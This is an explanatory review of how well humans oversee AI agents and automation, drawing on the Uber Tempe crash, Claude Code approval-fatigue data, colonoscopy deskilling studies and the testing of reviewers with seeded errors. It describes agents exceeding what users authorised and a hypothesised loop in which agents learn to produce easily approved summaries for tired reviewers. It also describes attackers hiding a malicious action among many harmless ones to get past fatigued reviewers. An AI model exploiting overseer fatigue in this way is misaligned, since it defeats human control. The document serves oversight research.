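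Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both novices and experts show automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites newer research that fits this conclusion, in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

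Training still matters for recognising errors. Many objects look very different in an X-ray image, so screeners need initial and recurrent training to reach and keep high detection rates, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Such training raises $d$ in the formula above, but a high $d$ doesn't help when a reviewer approves a change without reading it.

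### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. The operator's job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

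By most measures she was competent. She had completed a three-week course with written and driving tests, which included practice with motorised pedestrian dummies, some crossing away from crosswalks. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging, but that is a different task from noticing a hazard without a warning.

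The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the road. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's later simulations, the car avoided the pedestrian with that braking on in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

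The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB calculated from video that she looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from about six seconds to one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

A safety case that assumed an attentive operator would have been wrong about a third of the time. Suppose an operator never misses a hazard while watching the road but looks away as often as she did. That operator would fail about one time in three when a hazard needs an immediate response, so the case could claim at most a threefold reduction in risk from such hazards. It could claim a larger reduction for hazards that stay visible longer, since the operator may look up in time.

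Breaking the rules to watch a show is different from losing focus despite trying to pay attention. The NTSB acknowledged that the distraction was deliberate but also called it a typical effect of automation complacency. Both can be true, because a driver who had to steer could hardly have watched a show for most of the trip. Either way, the company needed to check whether its operators were watching the road. Cameras recorded them, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

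About five months earlier, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. That person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. When a tablet made this easier, Uber gave the task to the driver and could run more cars. Uber considered only the second person's official job. According to the NTSB, a second operator can also spot hazards and serves as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. Rutten and colleagues found the same kind of unwritten work when they examined the second airline pilot's role.

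### Approving an agent's requests

People who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands) often have to approve individual actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this "oversight degrades the overseer", which weakens the safeguard. Users have to judge the safety of each step while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. After many routine requests, they stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

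Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Their position paper includes no experiment, and nobody has shown the loop operating in a deployed product. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

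Anthropic has since published data on approval fatigue in Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also ran its automated classifier on the same commands. The published counts give the full comparison:

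| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The middle column matters most for a safety case that puts a person behind an automated checker. Of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, the testers caught 6, or about 5 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, but even 11 per cent would reduce the remaining risk by a factor of only 1.12, compared with the factor of ten that the payment company claims.

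Detection also fell within sessions, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous command at random. Testers with long sessions may therefore have differed in other ways. Anthropic also does not report how long testers looked at each request, which would help distinguish those who misjudged the command from those who never read it.

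There are reasons to think engineers would do better on their own systems. The testers were working on code they did not own, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The requests also interrupted their main task, coding, whereas a dedicated reviewer has no other task. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing human approvals with the classifier. But 5 per cent is very far from what most safety cases would need, and a developer that wants to claim its own approvers are better should run the same test on them.

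Many users have stopped approving individual actions. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that this share rises to over 40 per cent by the time users have run about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to be monitoring the agent continuously instead of approving each action, which may be sensible but depends on the kind of attention that failed in Tempe.

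Human review sometimes works. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a person refused an agent's harmful code. However, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the margin in several cases as narrow and dependent on human vigilance.

### Asking people less often

If attention is limited, a system may become safer by asking for less of it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with 125 agent actions and a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after $\ell$ requests is

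$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests and only one in five dangerous actions from the 65th onwards. When the system sends every action for review, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones get through. When it sends the riskiest 64 per cent, only 42 per cent do. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless ones are enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success.

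Turan acknowledges that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve. Data from Anthropic's testers provide some support for a decline, but the testers caught only 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, so assuming that a fresh reviewer is perfect is far too generous. The simulation justifies testing different numbers of requests on real people, but its estimate of the best number is unreliable.

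How often a reviewer sees a dangerous action depends on which actions the software handles itself, as well as how many. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If the software clears 900 safe actions, the reviewer sees 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous. If it instead blocks nine of the dangerous actions, the reviewer sees 991 actions, of which one is dangerous. The second arrangement stops more harm before the reviewer is involved, but leaves the reviewer looking for a very rare target. Under the first, nobody looks at a dangerous action that the software clears by mistake. In an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

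People may also give larger decisions more thought. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. This shows that users are willing to reject plans, but not that they find dangers in them, since some rejections must be about taste or wasted effort. Reviewing a plan can't replace reviewing actions if the agent may depart from the plan.

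Another proposal is to adjust the number of alerts to the reviewer's workload. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a system for submarines that would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as depth and nearby traffic, and hold back low-value alerts when the crew is overloaded. Because this could suppress alerts just when an attack would do most damage, the system would lower the threshold for alerts whenever outside connections make an attack more likely, however busy the crew is. Conklin, Gao and North have not yet tested whether their workload estimate predicts how well people review alerts.

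### Keeping people attentive

Other remedies try to make better use of the attention people have. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't anchor theirs. They cite evidence that such measures reduce overreliance, and that users may like these systems less. The method suits a radiologist, who can read a scan before seeing the software's verdict. It is harder for an approver to use, because the agent's proposed action is what they are reviewing. An approver could still decide whether a change is safe before reading the agent's explanation or the checker's result. This takes time, so it is realistic only if the company has already cut the number of requests.

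Making people slow down seems to do little to help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce people's tendency to miss such targets, including forced slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. Planted errors could provide such bursts in AI oversight. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but how often a target appeared affected performance more than the reward did.

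Breaks and rotation are easier to justify for monitors than for approvers. In one early study cited in *The vigilance decrement*, response times lengthened during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, although in laboratory studies performance declines well within the first hour. Rotation would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator was about two and a half hours into her shift but had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The NTSB found no sign of fatigue, and she had started the show before the car left the depot. For approvers, rest doesn't change how often they encounter dangerous changes.

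After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes begin to address the problem, but it had no data on how well they worked. The camera system would have caught an operator watching her phone, but it can't detect whether someone looking at the road, or at a screen of code, is thinking about it.

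Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether approvers review faster while their approval rates stay the same, or take no longer when the work gets more complex. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer whose employer demands at least a minute per change can open the change and wait. Review times are therefore better for finding bad reviews than for proving that a review was good. If the payment company's logs show that someone approved a 600-line change in four seconds, the safety case should give that approval no credit, however well the reviewer scored in March.

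## How fast does skill fade when AI does the routine work?

Some reviewers read every change carefully and still approve a harmful one because they can no longer recognise the error. The skill of recognising errors probably fades without practice, and by November the payment company's reviewers were getting little practice. But research on pilots and doctors does not provide a rate of loss that the company could use in its safety case, and studies of doctors have conflicting findings on whether using AI causes any loss.

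### Automation removes the practice operators need

The argument for expecting skill to fade is much older than today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants where engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Operators who take over usually have a fault to deal with, which demands more skill than ordinary running, but they no longer do the ordinary running that kept their skill up.

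An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. That makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people recall most easily what they use often. They build that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so Bainbridge expects people to retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

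Losing track of the current situation is a separate problem from fading skill. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. A person who has to take over when an AI system fails could have all the necessary skill and still lack that understanding. Time to catch up might provide it, but more practice would not.

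Bainbridge suggests preserving skill through a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that is impractical, time on a simulator. Operators may welcome manual control. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Simulation can also provide the practice, and Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. But a simulator cannot prepare people for faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge would also train them in general problem-solving strategies.

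Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators learn the least from their ordinary work. An AI developer would be tempted instead to cut its reviewers' training as the model's error rate fell. Her paper explains why skill should fade but contains few measurements, and it does not show whether the loss takes weeks or years.

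### Which skills fade first?

According to Gan and Gan's summary of a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, unused skills decay faster for cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than for physical ones. Code review is cognitive and demands accuracy, so it is probably one of the skills that fade faster. A 2020 review of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues found that retention depends on the initial training, on practice or refresher courses, and on the complexity of the task. Reviewers who stop practising at the same time may therefore lose the skill at different rates, and a single retraining interval for the whole team will be too long for some.

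Casner and colleagues reported a similar pattern among pilots in 2014. In simulator tests, pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. If code reviewers lose skills in the same order, they will still move quickly through the review screen and know how to block a release, but be worse at working out why a change is wrong. A manager watching them work might not notice the decline.

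Recent practice also seems to matter more than seniority. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) studied 126 randomly selected airline pilots as they flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flight experience or the time since flight school.

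These results support the rules that make pilots and reactor operators keep working to stay qualified. They are weaker evidence that practice caused the better flying, because neither study assigned pilots to practise more or less. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. Even so, the payment company would probably learn more by asking when each reviewer last debugged a program without AI than by asking how long they have been an engineer.

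### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

The closest evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

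Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, so the doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

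Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' sex and whether they were over 60. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors' rates rose.

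If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the adenoma patients they would previously have caught. If the payment company's reviewers lost the same share of their detection, they would miss 26 per cent of errors instead of 6 per cent.

But the patients may not have been alike. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern, even after the statistical adjustments. She also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

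In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired because the number of examinations nearly doubled. This is possible, but the new patients partly filled time that the clinics had spent on screening, so the doctors' total workload may not have doubled. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

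Detection was also lower than expected in examinations with AI. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, so something may have lowered detection both with and without AI in those months. Deskilling could explain this if the doctors had begun to search less carefully in every examination and the software made up only part of the difference. A change in the patients could also explain it, and the gap between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent is small enough to be chance.

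The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped by 15.1 points, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped by 2.9, a drop that could be due to chance. The two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI helped, and another in which doctors got worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in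 which doctors practise a task less once a tool reliably does it and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

A safety case has to count the lower detection rate whatever the cause, but the cause affects how quickly people could recover. A doctor who has only stopped searching carefully might return to normal within days of being told that the software is gone, but one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale growth would need retraining. In their reply to the letters, printed alongside van de Sande and colleagues' comments, the Polish researchers wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials should establish whether the effect is real.

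### Later studies found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial tested the idea over a longer period. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Instead of adenomas, the researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, that they judged to be at least five millimetres across:

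| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps than at the start and three found more, as one would expect if AI had made no difference.

The trial does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The inexperienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. A few of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

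Pedersen and colleagues think both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect might disappear once people stop using AI. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, but it would do little to reassure a company whose reviewers use an automated checker every day. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software much and so kept practising their own detection. The software did not improve their detection, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it.

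A single-centre study is evidence against the idea that the loss appears only while people are still using AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed the software in half of the centre's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 patients over three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas beforehand maintained their higher rate. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could mask a loss.

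Colonoscopy has been studied more than most kinds of checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. On balance, the later results make it less likely that a few months of AI use commonly lowers experienced doctors' detection rates by a fifth. They provide little evidence about people who hand over far more of their work. The polyp software only draws a box on the screen while the doctor still steers the camera and searches, whereas a coding agent can write the whole program.

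### Skills that people never acquire

Experienced overseers learned their skills before AI took over the routine work. Bainbridge described the same situation in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring newly automated plants. She reported concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

A company can miss this problem if it checks only whether individuals have declined. Suppose four of the payment company's reviewers still find 94 per cent of seeded errors, and two new graduates, who have always programmed with AI, find 70 per cent. Nobody has lost any skill since March, but the team's average has fallen to 86 per cent and its miss rate has more than doubled. A refresher course would not help the graduates much, because they never had the skill it is meant to restore.

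Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI hinders learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could consult a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

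Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The AI users were not significantly faster either. The gap in scores appeared among programmers with one to three years' experience and among those with more than seven. It was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI became better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The large gap in debugging is worrying because code reviewers need to find errors, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison.

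How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Four programmers who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average for programmers without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the best scorers may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the results suggest that a company could let its trainees use AI and require them to explain or debug the code themselves.

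InfoQ (2026) quotes the writer Tom Smykowski's objection that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The objection is fair, but AI overseers often have to learn new things because the software they review and the model that writes it both keep changing. A more serious limitation is that Shen and Tamkin tested people immediately after the tasks, so we don't know whether programmers who scored badly would have caught up over the following weeks or fallen further behind. Today's coding agents need much less input than a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to impair learning more because people no longer have to think about what to ask.

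The experiment also showed how hard it can be to measure people's unaided skill. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to move to a platform that let them check screen recordings. An employer that tests its reviewers remotely could easily measure the AI's skill instead of theirs.

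The Norwegian trial gives a hint of what happens over a longer period. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps during the months they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no improvement once it was gone. Good results from a trainee who works with AI are therefore weak evidence that the trainee could take over from it.

### Why these studies do not give a rate

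None of these studies measured how quickly people who oversee AI agents lose the ability to find errors. Mitchell and colleagues base their warning that oversight degrades the overseer partly on research into other tasks, such as essay writing. Gan and Gan, who built a mathematical model of the danger, concluded in September 2026 that none of the evidence they reviewed isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to find errors unaided.

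It is hard to choose a remedy because the cause is unproven. If reviewers miss errors because they have stopped practising, the company should give them regular work without AI. If they miss errors because they expect the checker to catch them, practice may help less than telling them clearly when the checker is off. If they are overloaded, extra practice could make things worse by taking time they need for reviewing.

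Even if lost practice fully explained the decline, a before-and-after comparison would also not be enough to set a retraining date. Suppose the payment company's reviewers lose a fifth of their ability to detect errors in three months, as the Polish doctors may have done. If the loss stops there, they will find 74 per cent of errors in November, eight months after the trial. If it continues at the same proportional rate, they will find only about 50 per cent. If the Norwegian results are the better guide, they may still find close to the 94 per cent they found in March. The credit they deserve in November could therefore range from twofold to seventeenfold, and the company cannot narrow that range without testing them again.

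## How can overseers' skill be measured, and how much must be held in reserve?

When the payment company next tests its reviewers, it should count the safe changes they reject as well as the harmful ones they catch. In March it recorded only that they found 188 of 200 seeded errors, a score people can reach through skill or by rejecting almost anything that looks odd. Signal detection theory uses both counts to distinguish skill from a readiness to reject. Gan and Gan use the same theory to calculate how much skill an organisation must keep for when its automated checker fails, which can be far more than a well-run organisation would otherwise choose to keep.

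### Telling skill from suspicion

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of harmful changes that they reject, and each harmful change they approve is a miss. Their false-alarm rate is the share of safe changes that they reject. Both rates go up when the reviewer becomes more suspicious.

The sensitivity index, written $d'$ and pronounced "d prime", stays the same when only the level of suspicion changes. It is the $d$ in the earlier formula for rare errors: the gap, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that harmful and safe changes make on a reviewer. A tester can't observe these impressions but can work out the gap from the two rates:

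$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.9) = 1.2816$ and $z(0.05) = -1.6449$. Three reviewers with the same 94 per cent hit rate could differ greatly in skill:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | Hit rate if held to 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
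| 94% | 5% | 3.20 | 94% |
| 94% | 40% | 1.81 | 56% |
| 94% | 94% | 0 | 5% |

The last reviewer rejects nearly everything and has no ability to tell harmful changes from safe ones.

In Gan and Gan's main example, reviewers without the automated checker catch half of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Their $d'$ is therefore $0 + 1.645 = 1.645$. To catch 90 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a $d'$ of 2.926.

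That looks like less than twice as much skill, but independent pieces of evidence add up in squares. If one source has a $d'$ of 3 and another has a $d'$ of 4, someone who combines them perfectly has a $d'$ of $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. Gan and Gan therefore measure capability in units of $d'^2$. They assume that people with no training for the task would have 0.25 of these units, and count only what training adds:

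$$1.645^2 - 0.25 = 2.46, \qquad 2.926^2 - 0.25 = 8.31.$$

Going from 50 to 90 per cent detection takes about 3.4 times the trained capability. Training hours won't necessarily rise by the same factor, because the model's unit is evidence and some skills take less time to teach than others. But a manager who sees reviewers catching half the errors and assumes they are more than halfway to 90 per cent would badly underestimate the work left.

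### Testing with seeded errors

The company can test reviewers by planting errors in the changes they review, much as software engineers have long planted faults in programs to check their tests. It chooses a class of error, such as faulty currency conversions, and mixes the planted examples with clean changes so that it can count false alarms. It uses new examples each time.

Gan and Gan recommend testing the same people with and without the automated checker. The difference in $d'^2$ is what the checker adds for those people, and the score without it is what remains if the checker fails. The test without the checker should use the kind of work reviewers would face after such a failure. A checker may fail because the software has changed in ways it was not built for, and the reviewers would then face unfamiliar code too. If the safety case depends on a quick response, the company should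 also time the decisions, because $d'$ does not measure speed.

### What airports have learned from false threats

Airports have run such tests for many years. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added the threat to the picture. They then inspect the bag again without the added image. A company that planted errors in live code review would similarly need to remove them before they reached the live system.

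Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, covering 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a false threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on false threats also did better on real items, and a screener's odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score.

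Screeners' scores on false threats were good for ranking them but too high to use as detection rates. Screeners caught 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of the false threats. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90 per cent to catch 90 per cent of real threats. A safety case that copied its detection rate from a seeding programme would make the same mistake.

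The gap may exist partly because some false threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from their own airport. After correcting for their sampling, they found that 34 per cent of the images contained visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. Planted errors in code could also be recognisable as planted, for instance if the tester's programming style differs from the AI system's.

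The airport data also had no usable false-alarm rate. The machines counted how often screeners rejected bags without a false threat, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate $d'$. Showing screeners complete prepared images, some with a threat and some without, would solve this problem. A code reviewer's queue could easily include prepared changes of both kinds.

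The way an organisation runs its tests can spoil the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested its screeners. Security directors had to check screeners' scores on false threats every month and send those who fell below a target for more training. In 2013 nearly 14 per cent of airports sent no scores to the national database, partly because new machines had compatibility problems. The TSA also ran a separate programme of covert tests, and it hired a contractor to repeat the local staff's tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse when the contractor ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and one small airport had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The payment company should likewise not leave its tests to a colleague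 who sits beside the reviewers.

### Seeding changes what it measures

Planted errors also make errors more common, which should help people find them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this on students searching for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays containing a T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms did not rise, although they had in Wolfe's earlier experiment with bursts of targets. In a later version with two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent.

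When students searched for both Ts and Os but only one of the letters was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often, and did not look at more items. Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing code, but the result suggests that a company that plants only currency errors may improve its reviewers' detection of those errors and learn nothing about their ability to find a hidden back door. The reviewers' score would also include an improvement that doesn't carry over to other errors.

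McCarley, Kramer and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulated baggage-screening task. People who practised finding knives in X-ray images improved at recognising knives but not at scanning the bag, and they did worse when unfamiliar objects appeared. Seeded errors should therefore cover every class of error named in the safety case, and the company should keep some examples out of training for tests.

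### How many errors does a test need?

A reviewer who misses 10 per cent of errors has just under a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). If a reviewer catches all 29 seeded errors in a test, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that their miss rate is below 10 per cent on errors of that kind. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent requires catching all of 299 seeded errors, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. If the reviewer misses one error, the tests need 46 and 473 errors respectively.

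By this standard, the March trial was large enough to assess the team as a whole. The team missed 12 of 200 seeded errors, which supports an average miss rate below 10 per cent on similar errors. But if the six reviewers divided the errors evenly, each saw only about 33. A reviewer who missed two of those could have a true miss rate as high as 18 per cent, so the trial would not reveal a weak reviewer on a good team.

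Comparing individuals takes more tests still. Buser and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them rather than luck. With about 100 false threats per screener, 70 per cent of the variation was real, which they consider adequate for a rough comparison. If a score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend at least 80 per cent, which took 214 false threats on average. More false threats were needed as the screeners' hit rate approached 90 per cent, because their scores differed less, and replacing the easiest images would help with this.

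If the payment company planted errors at the airport's rate among its 10,000 changes a year, each of its six reviewers would see about 48 a year. Reaching 100 planted errors per reviewer would take about two years, and the company would probably have updated its AI system several times by then. Short dedicated test sessions can supply more cases, but reviewers may be more alert in them than in their ordinary work.

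Estimates of $d'$ are also imprecise in tests of a practical size. With 100 faulty and 100 clean changes, Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25 for the reviewers in their example, who catch half the errors. The true $d'$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14, which means catching between 31 and 69 per cent of errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean changes, because five false alarms are too few to estimate a rate well. With 400 clean changes instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. Clean changes are easy to find, so a company should use plenty of them.

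Such a test can easily show that these reviewers are far from 90 per cent detection, but not how fast they are losing skill. A 15 per cent loss of trained capability between two tests is a fall of 0.37 units, and each test has a standard error of about 0.8 units. To measure the loss, the company would need longer intervals between tests, many more cases or results pooled across people.

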